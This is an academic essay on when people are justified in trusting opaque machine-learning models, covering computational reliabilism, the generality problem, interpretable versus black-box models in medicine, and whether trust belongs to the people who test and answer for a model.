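Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, made such an addition for computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They agree with Goldman that a researcher can be justified in believing a result without checking every step of the computation. But they expect her to give reasons to think the simulation is reliable, such as checks of the code, comparisons with measurements, agreement among different models, the past success of similar methods, and expert knowledge. Those reasons need support in turn. For instance, a simulation of how neighbourhoods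 become segregated cannot be trusted if its starting positions come from a faulty random-number generator. Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts two definitions of justification. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

- **Transparency.** A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output just in case someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path.
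- **Computational reliabilism.** A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and to this end its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of various reliability indicators.

Durán understands reliability as a propensity, meaning it depends on what the algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that never come up. A track record is only evidence of this. If a network has read 5,000 scans from one machine without an error but would fail on scans from any other, it is unreliable for hospital scans in general. For opaque models, the choice between propensity and frequency matters a good deal, because a propensity over "an appropriate range" means little until someone specifies the range. Durán says, however, that nothing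 in his chapter depends on this choice.

### Three types of reliability indicator

Reliability indicators are the methods, measurements and practices that give people grounds for calling an algorithm reliable. Durán sorts them into three types.

Indicators of technical performance include accuracy, error rates and sound handling of data. For example, developers can compare a model's forecast of how a disease will progress with what happened to earlier patients with the same form of it. Failures are also indicators, such as those of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software enough, and its error messages were so cryptic that operators did not know how to respond.

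The indicators of scientific practice concern how well an algorithm incorporates what a field already knows. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used in 2020 to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. It draws on medical papers and a map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, and it identified baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Durán imagines a second version that finds the same drug by matching patterns in data, without this knowledge. He calls such systems "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks people should not take their outputs at face value, though clinical trials could later justify believing them.

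Durán's last type, the social construction of reliability, covers debate, replication and other scrutiny by people outside the project. After the announcement about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with poor immunity. The team that had proposed the drug largely accepted the concern, and research continued with that limit in mind.

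Baricitinib is an easy case for the theory because researchers could test the drug itself and ignore how the computer had found it, as with the conjecture about knots. A network's reading of a scan is usually harder to check.

Durán holds that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, even when combined with scientific practice. London, by contrast, would accept a model with no theory behind it if trials showed that it helped patients. Their views are closer if trials count as social scrutiny, because Durán also allows later testing to justify the output of a system that only matches patterns. They still disagree about a model that has tested well but has no connection to existing knowledge.

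### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main warning is about this kind of model. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 were of people with no convictions, and the rest were of people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an area under the curve of 0.954. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

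The researchers had made some effort to rule out mistakes. To check that the network had not memorised its examples, they retrained it with the two labels assigned at random. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. They also considered lighting, camera angle and clothing, and got results similar to the original ones when they changed the network's design.

Durán says the score means that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but an area under the curve measures how well a network ranks pairs of faces. The difference matters when judging a single face. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of offenders and 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, of whom 100 are offenders, it would flag 90 offenders and 990 innocent people, so only one flagged person in twelve would be an offender.

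Durán's own objections would apply even if the figure truly measured accuracy. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens made accurate predictions but was wrong about how planets move. Developers can also raise accuracy by choosing convenient data and adjusting a network's many settings. Above all, Wu and Zhang's network has no connection to what researchers know about crime. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, but the network's only input was faces.

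His charge that Wu and Zhang reason in a circle is less convincing. He says that when they cite the score, they justify the outputs with the same functions that produced them, but a test score compares outputs with labels that come from outside the network. The problem is the labels, which record that someone was convicted or wanted. Even predicting them perfectly would not show that criminals have a distinctive face, since police and courts may treat people differently because of how they look. The random-label check doesn't help, because if the convicted people had only smiled less in their photographs, shuffling the labels would have destroyed that pattern too, and accuracy would have fallen in the same way.

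By these indicators, the classifier does fairly well on technical performance but fails on scientific practice and social scrutiny. Durán (2025) writes in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that no scientific debate followed the findings, although Wu and Zhang published a reply to their critics in 2017. The verdict is surely correct, but it is harder to say why a reliabilist should reach it. The indicators might be evidence of how often an algorithm is right, in which case the missing link to criminology is a reason to suspect that the score is misleading. But if they are part of what reliability means, the classifier would fail even if it were nearly always right, and the theory would no longer be about reliability in Goldman's sense.

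Reading the indicators as evidence makes better sense, but then a missing theory cannot count too heavily against a model. Networks can tell patients' race from chest X-rays, though nobody had a theory that predicted this. Better testing separates that finding from the one about criminal faces. The networks only had to predict self-reported race, and the result held up on outside images and against several other explanations. A strict defender of tested records could therefore reject the face classifier because its test was bad, without asking for a theory of crime.

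### The generality problem

Process reliabilists have to say which process a belief came from, and there is usually more than one way to describe it. Goldman noticed the difficulty in 1979. Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, describes it as the problem of finding, for any belief, the type of process that matters for whether the belief is justified. An opaque model makes the problem easy to see. Suppose that a network finds signs of pneumonia in an X-ray that a nurse took with a portable scanner at a hospital called Northside, and that the network's test results look like this:

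| Description of the process | Test cases | Share correct | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| This network, all hospitals | 10,000 | 92% | 1.4 points |
| This network at Northside | 1,000 | 85% | 4.3 points |
| This network at Northside, portable scanner | 100 | 70% | 14 points |

*Invented figures, with margins for 95% confidence.*

All three descriptions fit the X-ray. If a doctor needs a process that is right at least 80% of the time, she is justified in trusting the answer under the first two descriptions and apparently not under the third. The third fits her patient most closely, but the network's true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from 56% to 84%. She could also narrow the description to patients over 70, then to patients over 70 with a pacemaker, and so on until it covers only the case in front of her. The network's reliability would then be either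 100% or 0%, depending on whether this answer is right.

Real models vary in the same way. One of the networks that told men's retinas from women's did worse on photographs from elsewhere than on its developers' own. Durán acknowledges such variation when he says that an algorithm may be only "locally" reliable. He mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which had a good reputation in the United States but often disagreed with local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. This is rather weak evidence, because agreeing with doctors is not the same as being right, and Durán notes reports that many of the claims for the system were exaggerated.

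A common reply is that the problem is not unique to reliabilism, and Kampa reports the suggestion that every major theory of justification faces it. It certainly arises for human experts. A radiologist may be excellent in general, average when reading children's scans and poor at four in the morning. This is a fair defence of reliabilism against its rivals, but it does not tell the doctor at Northside which figure to use.

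Other philosophers have looked for a statistical rule for choosing the class of cases. *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, by Dutant and Olsson, examines a proposal by James Beebe that Goldman singled out as an interesting candidate. Roughly, one keeps dividing the cases as long as a division changes how often the process is right, then uses the broadest class that needs no further division. In the example, the hospital and the scanner both make a difference, so the 70% figure is better than the 92% one. But it is hard to know when to stop dividing. A trained network normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so a fine enough division will always separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Calling the process reliable would then mean only that the answer is right, which is what the doctor wanted to find out. She can avoid this by dividing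 only by things the hospital records, such as age and scanner, but then she will miss any difference that it doesn't record.

London's conditions offer a more practical solution. If regulators approve a network for detecting pneumonia in adults on fixed scanners, they have chosen the process type in advance, and the developers know which cases to test. The choice is partly a matter of convention, and the network can still do badly on a small group of patients within the approved use. But choosing in advance prevents people from picking the description that gives the best score after they have seen the results.

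### Rare errors and changed conditions

A high success rate can also hide an error so bad that people should stop relying on the algorithm. Humphreys raised this objection in a 2020 lecture, and Durán wrote an article on reliabilist epistemology in reply. One example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software included parts that had worked well on the Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store a number for the new rocket's horizontal velocity that was too large for the format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. One failure after so many successes hardly changes the success rate, but nobody would have kept using the software unchanged.

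Durán argues that people can sometimes keep their confidence in an algorithm after such an error. He calls a random error epistemic bad luck and thinks the algorithm may still be reliable. To check whether the error was random, one reruns the algorithm under similar conditions, and if the same error returns, it is almost certainly systematic. This test makes sense for a glitch in a computer's memory but is of little use for most trained networks, because a network with fixed weights will usually repeat its mistake on the same image.

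Durán sorts systematic errors by what was wrong with the indicators. Some indicators are adequate only under certain conditions. For example, a face-recognition program that works well on uncovered faces may misidentify people in surgical masks. Durán would suspend judgement about the program while people wear masks, without calling it unreliable altogether. Other indicators are the wrong ones, as with the criminal faces, and people must give them up once a better one is available. Sometimes an indicator is missing. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because the records listed her pets' medicines under her name. Durán would leave such cases to doctors and other experts, who can overrule the program's output.

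The rule about masks comes closest to answering the generality problem, because it ties a claim of reliability to the conditions that supported it. But the rule only helps if someone recognises that conditions have changed. Anyone can see a mask or fog, whereas a network may depend on an image feature that no one can see, and that feature may change without anyone knowing.

Durán's examples also show how easily people can protect a claim of reliability by narrowing it. He says that NarxCare was reliable in all other cases, and that BenevolentAI remains reliable for everyone except patients with weakened immunity. Any algorithm is reliable if one leaves out the cases it gets wrong, so an exception is useful only if people can state it before the next case arrives. Doctors can check patients for weakened immunity, but they can't identify "people like this woman" until someone has worked out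 that the pets' medicines were the cause.

### What a record leaves out

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, broadly accept computational reliabilism but think it locates reliability in the wrong place. The theory is about when people's beliefs are justified, and a belief depends on how someone interprets the output as well as on the algorithm. In their example, a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A new user may take it as certain that there is a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a belief through a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another. Durán has moved in this direction. The published version of his chapter in *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) replaces "reliable algorithm" in the definition with "reliable algorithmic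 system", which includes the program's social and technical surroundings.

The correction is right, but it makes the generality problem harder, because a process type now has to include the reader as well as the network, the scanner and the hospital. A test of the network alone does not measure how often its users end up with true beliefs.

Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilists have not said how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They suggest that the threshold should rise with the stakes. Someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays may know it well enough if being wrong would mean a small fine, but ought to check if it would mean disaster. They also want separate limits for false alarms and missed cases. On this view, a record that justifies using a model to sort holiday photographs may not justify using a similar one to look for tumours.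 They give no figures, so the people in charge of each use would have to set them.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) presents a more modest version of the theory, applying computational reliabilism to people and AI systems working together. In this version, a system's reliability gives a person defeasible reasons (ones that other evidence can outweigh) to use its outputs in acting and in further thinking. This is easier to defend than the claim that a reliable algorithm is enough to justify belief. A doctor at Northside could take the network's general record as a reason to accept its answer and the portable scanner as a reason to doubt it, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

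The most direct challenge is to the claim that people can judge reliability from outside the algorithm. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) questions how indicators pass justification on to an algorithm's results and argues that a technical system cannot be reliable without certain internal features. He also points to a special kind of opacity about errors. Durán's own article illustrates this opacity with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's remark that when a deep network goes wrong, people cannot tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a change in the environment. But Durán's remedies depend on knowing where the fault is, because each kind of failed indicator calls for a different response.

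A record can show how often errors occur and, with enough cases, in which recorded groups they are most common. People generally need some knowledge of how the system works to figure out why errors occur, and so where to expect the next ones. Schmidt and Blatt accept this in part. They want developers to give independent certifiers a description of a system's main components and design choices, and of the problems the developers expect, even when no one can explain the system's individual answers.

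## The view that we must understand how the model reaches its answers

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine-learning methods for estimating the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best estimates. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to try on real patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

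### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains this decision. Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, and according to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. In fact, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' death rate.

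Nobody observed the neural network ranking asthma patients as low-risk, although London writes that it did. The researchers saw this pattern in the readable program and inferred that networks trained on the same data must have learned it too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they gave up on the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care and therefore looked low-risk, and a network might have learned, unnoticed, to recommend sending them home.

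A held-out test would not have revealed the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients, so a model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have scored well on them. Caruana (2017) made the general point in a talk about a model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95. He wrote on a slide that the model was not safe to use and that a "human expert MUST be able to understand and edit model before use".

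Caruana and his colleagues proposed an interpretable model, which is a model simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. They trained it on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the old project, with 46 facts about each. If p is a patient's probability of dying, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each x is a fact such as age, temperature or whether the patient has asthma. Each f turns one fact, or occasionally a pair of facts, into points of risk, and b sets the average. Doctors can view each f as a graph and edit it. Suppose a patient's other facts add up to a 10% risk of dying. If the asthma graph takes off half a point, the estimate falls to about 6%. If a doctor redraws the graph so that asthma adds half a point, the estimate rises to more than 15%.

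The asthma pattern turned up again in the new model, along with two similar ones that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape, which led the group to discover that the records contained no values between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero.

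### London's reply

London agrees that nobody should use such a model to decide whom to send home, but he blames the records it learned from, not its opacity. Those records show only what happened to people after treatment, so a hospital can't use the predictions to decide who can do without care. London points out that this limit applies to all patients, with or without asthma. The prediction was still correct for patients under standard care, and a hospital could use such predictions to find groups of patients who often die despite that care and might need more.

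He adds that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthma patients are at high risk outside intensive care. That would work only if the records included enough asthma patients treated elsewhere. If nearly all of them went to intensive care, no model could learn from the records what happens to them without it.

London is right about what went wrong. The logistic regression that the project preferred had also learned that asthma lowered risk, so its readability did not stop it from learning a misleading pattern in the data. His point also shows that an expert's repair may achieve little. Doctors noticed the asthma graph because it sloped the wrong way. If hospitals also treated patients with very high fevers more aggressively, the graph for temperature would rise less steeply than it should, but nobody would think it odd because it would still rise. And even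 after a doctor has decided that asthma should add to the risk, she cannot work out from the data how much it should add.

But Caruana and colleagues explain better how people discover such a fault. London proposes that researchers test the model prospectively on the decision it is meant to support. A trial that sent home the patients the model rated low-risk would probably expose the asthma problem, but it would do so by making asthma patients sicker. Researchers found the problem by reading the rule, before anyone was harmed. They could in principle have found it by thinking hard about what the records measured, but they would have had to think of asthma first.

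### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models from the start. A hospital with an accurate network could instead keep it and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that the network or a separate method produces afterwards, but Rudin argues that this is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

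One of her reasons is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If a simple set of rules agreed with a network on every possible patient, the hospital could use the rules and discard the network. A network that is still needed must therefore differ from the rules somewhere, and users generally don't know where. The rules could agree with the network on most patients and still be wrong about what it does with every member of a small group, such as pregnant women.

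This reasoning applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, not to those that cover a single decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses statements such as "the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more." Such a statement can be entirely true of one decision, though people can learn little from it about how the model treats anyone else.

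Other philosophers accept that explanations are approximate but think they can still be useful. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that scientists understand much of the world through idealised models that are literally false. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues similarly that even an approximate explanation may help doctors work more accurately with a system and justify decisions based on it. Experiments have to determine whether explanations do help in practice. The comparison with science is only partly reassuring, because engineers who ignore air resistance usually know when it matters, while a doctor with an approximate account of a network has no similar guide to where the approximation fails.

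Rudin's other main claim is that people often give up nothing by choosing an interpretable model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* supports this for two tasks, predicting deaths from pneumonia and predicting which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Can people read it? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
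| Graphs of single facts | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Graphs of single facts and pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests (many decision trees combined) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

*Results on patients kept out of training, from Caruana and colleagues.*

The best readable model comes first on one task and nearly ties for first on the other. The comparison does not include a neural network, but on these pneumonia patients the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the best readable model. The networks had a much larger lead on another set of patients, for which Caruana and colleagues give no result from their new method.

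Both tasks use structured data, in which each column already stands for something a doctor can name. In an image, the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a graph of risk against that brightness would be useless. Someone first has to turn the pixels into named quantities, which may lose information. When Yamashita and colleagues did this for photographs of the retina, their readable model was roughly six points less accurate than a network at telling men from women. Rudin does not treat images as an exception, however, and includes computer vision among the fields in which interpretable models could potentially replace black boxes. Language is harder still, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. No model that people can follow from input to output comes close to a large language model at answering questions or summarising documents.

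Even with structured data, a model in a readable form can be too large to read. The model that predicts returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than trying to examine them all. A problem like the asthma rule could easily go unnoticed among the rest. Páez quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton as saying that very large linear models, long lists of rules and deep decision trees may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

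*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further than these results allow. It argues that machine learning was developed on low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, and that it is unclear whether anyone ever needs a black box for a high-stakes decision. The need seems clear enough when a network finds more cancers than any readable rule. The paper's complaint that most people never try to build an interpretable model is more persuasive. Until they try, they can't know whether such a model would be less accurate, and for tables of patient records it may well not be.

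### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Accuracy might also be the wrong standard. Someone glances at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and by chance it is 8:14. Her belief is true, and she has a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right. But she does not know what time it is. Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that an accurate model can leave its users in a similar position.

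He discusses a network that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. The collections differed in how much space there was above the patients' shoulders, and the network partly relied on this difference. Even if such a network did reasonably well in practice, whether it was right about a patient would depend partly on how they were positioned.

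Vandenburgh takes trusting a model to mean treating its output as enough for belief. People who trust it stop inquiring and act, and he thinks this is appropriate only when they are in a position to know that the output is true. He compares this to a court case in which the Blue Bus company should not be found liable for a crash only because it runs 80% of the city's buses. A court that blamed the company for every crash would be right most of the time, but the figure has no direct bearing on who caused this one. Some accurate models offer no better evidence. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never reports it is right 98% of the time, regardless of its input.

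To say what knowledge requires beyond a true and justified belief, Vandenburgh uses the safety condition, which several philosophers have defended. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Let w be the actual situation and d(w, w′) the distance between it and some other possible situation w′. A person's belief is safe if

it is true in every w′ with d(w, w′) < ε in which the person still holds it,

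where ε sets how similar a situation must be to count. The belief about the time fails, because a minute later the person would have looked at the same clock, formed the same belief and been wrong.

Vandenburgh applies the condition to a Covid detector that mistakes SARS, another viral lung disease, for Covid. To put numbers on his example, suppose that the detector reports Covid for 90% of patients who have Covid, for 90% of patients who have SARS, and for nobody else. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

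| | Hospital without SARS | Hospital with SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with Covid | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with SARS | 0 | 50 |
| Other patients | 900 | 850 |
| Reports of Covid | 90 | 135 |
| Share of those reports that are correct | 100% | 67% |
| Accuracy over all patients | 99% | 94.5% |

*Invented figures.*

At the hospital with SARS, any patient for whom the detector reports Covid could easily have been a SARS patient, even though an accuracy of 94.5% still looks excellent. According to Vandenburgh, nobody there can know from the report that a patient has Covid, even when the report is correct.

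A reliabilist can reach the same verdict without mentioning knowledge, by asking how often reports of Covid are right at this hospital. The two views give different verdicts when a shortcut keeps working. Vandenburgh imagines a program that tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the picture. It could be right nearly every time, yet he thinks its answers are unsafe, because it would mistake a warbler in front of water for a gull. Whether that possibility is close enough to matter depends on how one measures closeness. For the SARS case, he suggests that a possibility is close when it is probable enough. By that measure alone, a warbler in front of water would be a remote possibility wherever such scenes are rare, and the program's answers would be safe. Elsewhere he relies on an intuitive sense of which situations are similar, and he leaves a precise measure to future work.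 His argument is a good reason to ask what would have made a correct answer wrong, but it does not establish how many unlikely cases a model has to get right.

Safety doesn't require anyone to understand the model, either. Vandenburgh gives an example with two inputs, x and y, which are each 0 or 1. A model has to report x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, so the model is always right. A post-hoc explanation could correctly show that y affected the calculation, which looks like a fault because y is irrelevant. Someone who rejected the model for that reason would be rejecting one that makes no mistakes.

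Vandenburgh therefore treats explanations as fallible evidence about whether a model is robust, meaning that it would still be right if conditions changed. Explanations can also suggest what to test. Alex DeGrave and colleagues, who built the Covid detector, used such explanations to create images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and found that performance dropped. Huang and Grote report that some researchers regard explanations as only a sanity check, and prefer to prepare the data better or to detect inputs that differ from the training examples. If a black box passed enough tests of robustness, the argument from knowledge would give no further reason to reject it.

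### Three kinds of transparency

People who ask to understand a model may want quite different things. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a system turns an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the computer code carries out that algorithm.
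- Run transparency is knowledge of what the program did on a particular occasion, including the hardware it ran on and the data it received.

Functional transparency revealed the asthma rule. Creel notes that a neural network involves two algorithms, one that trains it and one that it follows afterwards. Developers can describe the first but usually can't describe the second, which a doctor needs to know about.

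Other errors call for a different kind of transparency. The Ariane 5's guidance software tried to store a velocity in a format too small for it. An engineer could have fully understood the navigation method and still missed this, because the fault was in how the code implemented the method. NarxCare's mistake about the woman with sick pets came from the data. A full description of the scoring rules would not have shown that some of the medicines listed under her name were for animals.

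People who want to challenge a decision about themselves often need run transparency. Huang and Grote doubt that statements such as the one about earning $5,000 more help much when the decision rests on an error in the data, because they are an inefficient way to find the error. A list of the prescriptions that went into her score would have helped the woman more.

Creel thinks scientists are right to want transparency even from systems with a good record. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, software keeps about 100 of the 600 million collisions that occur each second and discards the rest. Physicists have considered giving this task to neural networks, and some are alarmed because they could not work out why a network had kept one collision and not another. Nobody can go back to the discarded collisions. When people cannot check a result independently, seeing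 how the system produced it may be the only way to notice that something went wrong. Creel does not claim that people can always have all three kinds of transparency, but separating them shows which kind a task needs, and people may be able to get that kind even when they cannot get the others.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its subject, usually limits what people can learn from the model more than opacity does. She is concerned with whether the model helps people understand its subject, such as a disease, rather than whether they understand the model itself.

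Her argument starts with a model that anyone can follow. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling studied segregation with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. He moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind, and the board ended up segregated. This showed how mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they had done so in any real city. Watching each coin move would not have settled that question. It required evidence about why residents move, and researchers found some only many years later.

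Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why they should remove a particular mole, at least on white skin, which most of its training images showed. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. The evidence connecting the patterns it uses to the causes of disease is weaker. The network did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because it relied partly on which tests doctors had ordered, and almost everyone gets tested for diabetes at routine check-ups.

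The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it picked out the gay man from a pair of men 91% of the time and the lesbian from a pair of women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also responded to grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. The three networks are equally opaque, but people learn very different amounts from them, so Sullivan concludes that the difference must come from the evidence.

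The pneumonia case fits this analysis. The project lacked evidence connecting deaths under treatment with the risk of dying without it, for the readable models as much as for the networks. In this respect, Sullivan's argument supports London's.

However, she does not show that people need no understanding of the model. She accepts that they would learn little from a system if they knew only its inputs and outputs. She also relies on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, to rule out networks that respond to the wrong thing, such as one that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. In her best example, medical knowledge about moles supports the melanoma network only if the network is responding to the mole. If it were responding to a ruler that doctors had placed beside suspicious moles, that knowledge would be irrelevant, and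 users would have to learn something about how the network worked to find this out.

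## The view that trust belongs to the people and checks around the model

Few doctors who use a melanoma network will test whether it responds to the mole or to a ruler beside it. Most will take the word of the people who did, as they take the word of pathologists and drug companies. Some philosophers think trust belongs with the people who check a model, and that others should rely on it only if those people are competent and honest and will take responsibility for it.

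### Epistemic dependence

The philosopher John Hardwig started the current debate about trust in science in 1985 by pointing out that researchers divide their work so finely that often no one can justify the whole result. A geneticist may use a statistician's analysis that she cannot check, while the statistician relies on laboratory work that he has never seen. This is epistemic dependence, in which a person holds a belief for reasons that other people have and that she has not checked. Koskinen (2023) explains in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that Hardwig saw two ways to describe the outcome. Either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it even though trust in colleagues replaces part of the evidence.

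The geneticist needs the statistician to be honest as well as competent, because careless or invented work can look fine from outside. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt stresses that researchers constantly trade one risk against another, for example when they decide how much evidence they need before calling a drug safe. Someone who can't follow the analysis also has to trust that the researchers made acceptable choices.

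This trust isn't blind, because scientists keep records so that others can retrace their work, and referees read papers before journals publish them. But relying on these checks also takes trust, since the geneticist usually can't tell whether the referees did their job. Koskinen calls this position the "necessary trust view". She finds it convincing and says most philosophers who study how scientists share knowledge accept it.

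Relying on a model's test record also means trusting the people behind the test. A hospital that reads that a network found 92 of every 100 cancers has usually not run the test itself. It trusts other people to have kept the test images out of training, labelled them correctly and reported the bad results along with the good ones. If those people were dishonest, the hospital cannot rely on the figure, however large the test was.

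### Koskinen's argument

Ordinary instruments fit this picture well. People who cross a bridge trust the engineers and builders, not the bridge. In the same way, a biologist can use a machine she doesn't understand because someone else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this chain. Her argument has five steps:

1. Scientists cannot avoid depending on work that they are unable to check.
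2. This is acceptable only if they have good reason to trust someone who answers for the work.
3. To answer fully for an instrument, a person must understand how it works, including the choices its makers built into it.
4. Nobody understands how an opaque model reaches its results, and that includes its developers.
5. The model cannot answer for itself, because it cannot take responsibility for anything.

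Therefore, scientists who use an opaque model's outputs as findings depend on something for which nobody can fully answer.

Koskinen illustrates the danger with a 2018 experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, colourful patch that anyone could print. When they put it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else was there. A scientist will probably notice if a classifier calls a seagull a toaster, but she may well miss a subtler mistake, and she has no colleague who knows the classifier well enough to warn her.

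Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no theory that fits both what scientists now do and the reasons for thinking that science needs trust. She does not conclude that scientists should give up these models.

The third step of the argument is the most open to question. Before anyone could explain how aspirin relieved pain, its makers could answer for what was in the tablets, and doctors could answer for the effects they had seen. Similarly, the developer of a network can say what data she used, how she tested the network, where it failed and which uses she would advise against, and others can hold her responsible if she lied or was careless. But she can't say why it gave a particular answer, or promise that it will cope with kinds of cases she never tested. So people can answer for much of an opaque model's performance, but not all of it, and the rest matters most where testing was limited.

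The same is true of the choices that worry Wilholt. A hospital can openly decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing one cancer, and set the network's threshold to match. But nobody decides which patients will suffer most of the remaining errors, because that depends on what the network learned.

### Whether AI raises a new problem

One reply is that scientists never needed to understand their instruments. Doboszewski and Elder defend this idea in their study of black hole imaging, using microscopes as an example. As far as the published debate shows, Koskinen's critics have not put it to her directly. If Doboszewski and Elder are right, the third step is false even for ordinary instruments, and AI only makes it more visible that scientists rely on instruments they don't understand.

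The reply shows that people can reasonably trust an instrument before they understand it, but not that a neural network is as predictable as a microscope. An expert can use the physics of light to work out how small a detail a microscope can show, whatever specimen is under it. Nobody can read a comparable limit from a network's weights, so users have to find its limits by testing.

Computational reliabilists would also reject Koskinen's starting point, since they think evidence of reliability is enough. She grants that Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists use opaque programs, but objects that they treat trust as mere reliance and leave out who is responsible. This will not persuade someone who thinks only reliability matters. The objection has more force against the theory's own list of evidence, because that list includes expert knowledge and, in Durán's later work, public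 debate and replication, which are only as good as the people who supply them.

Other philosophers have tried to extend the idea of a responsible person to include the machine. Andy Clark argues that a tool can become part of someone's mind. People use their memories without monitoring how memory works, so perhaps a scientist need not monitor a model that has become part of how she thinks. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life, even about memory. Historians don't accept recollections without question, because they know how often memory fails. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard also allow that a tool can become part of how a person thinks, but they require the person to be able to respond when something goes wrong. A scientist using an opaque classifier often won't know when something has gone wrong.

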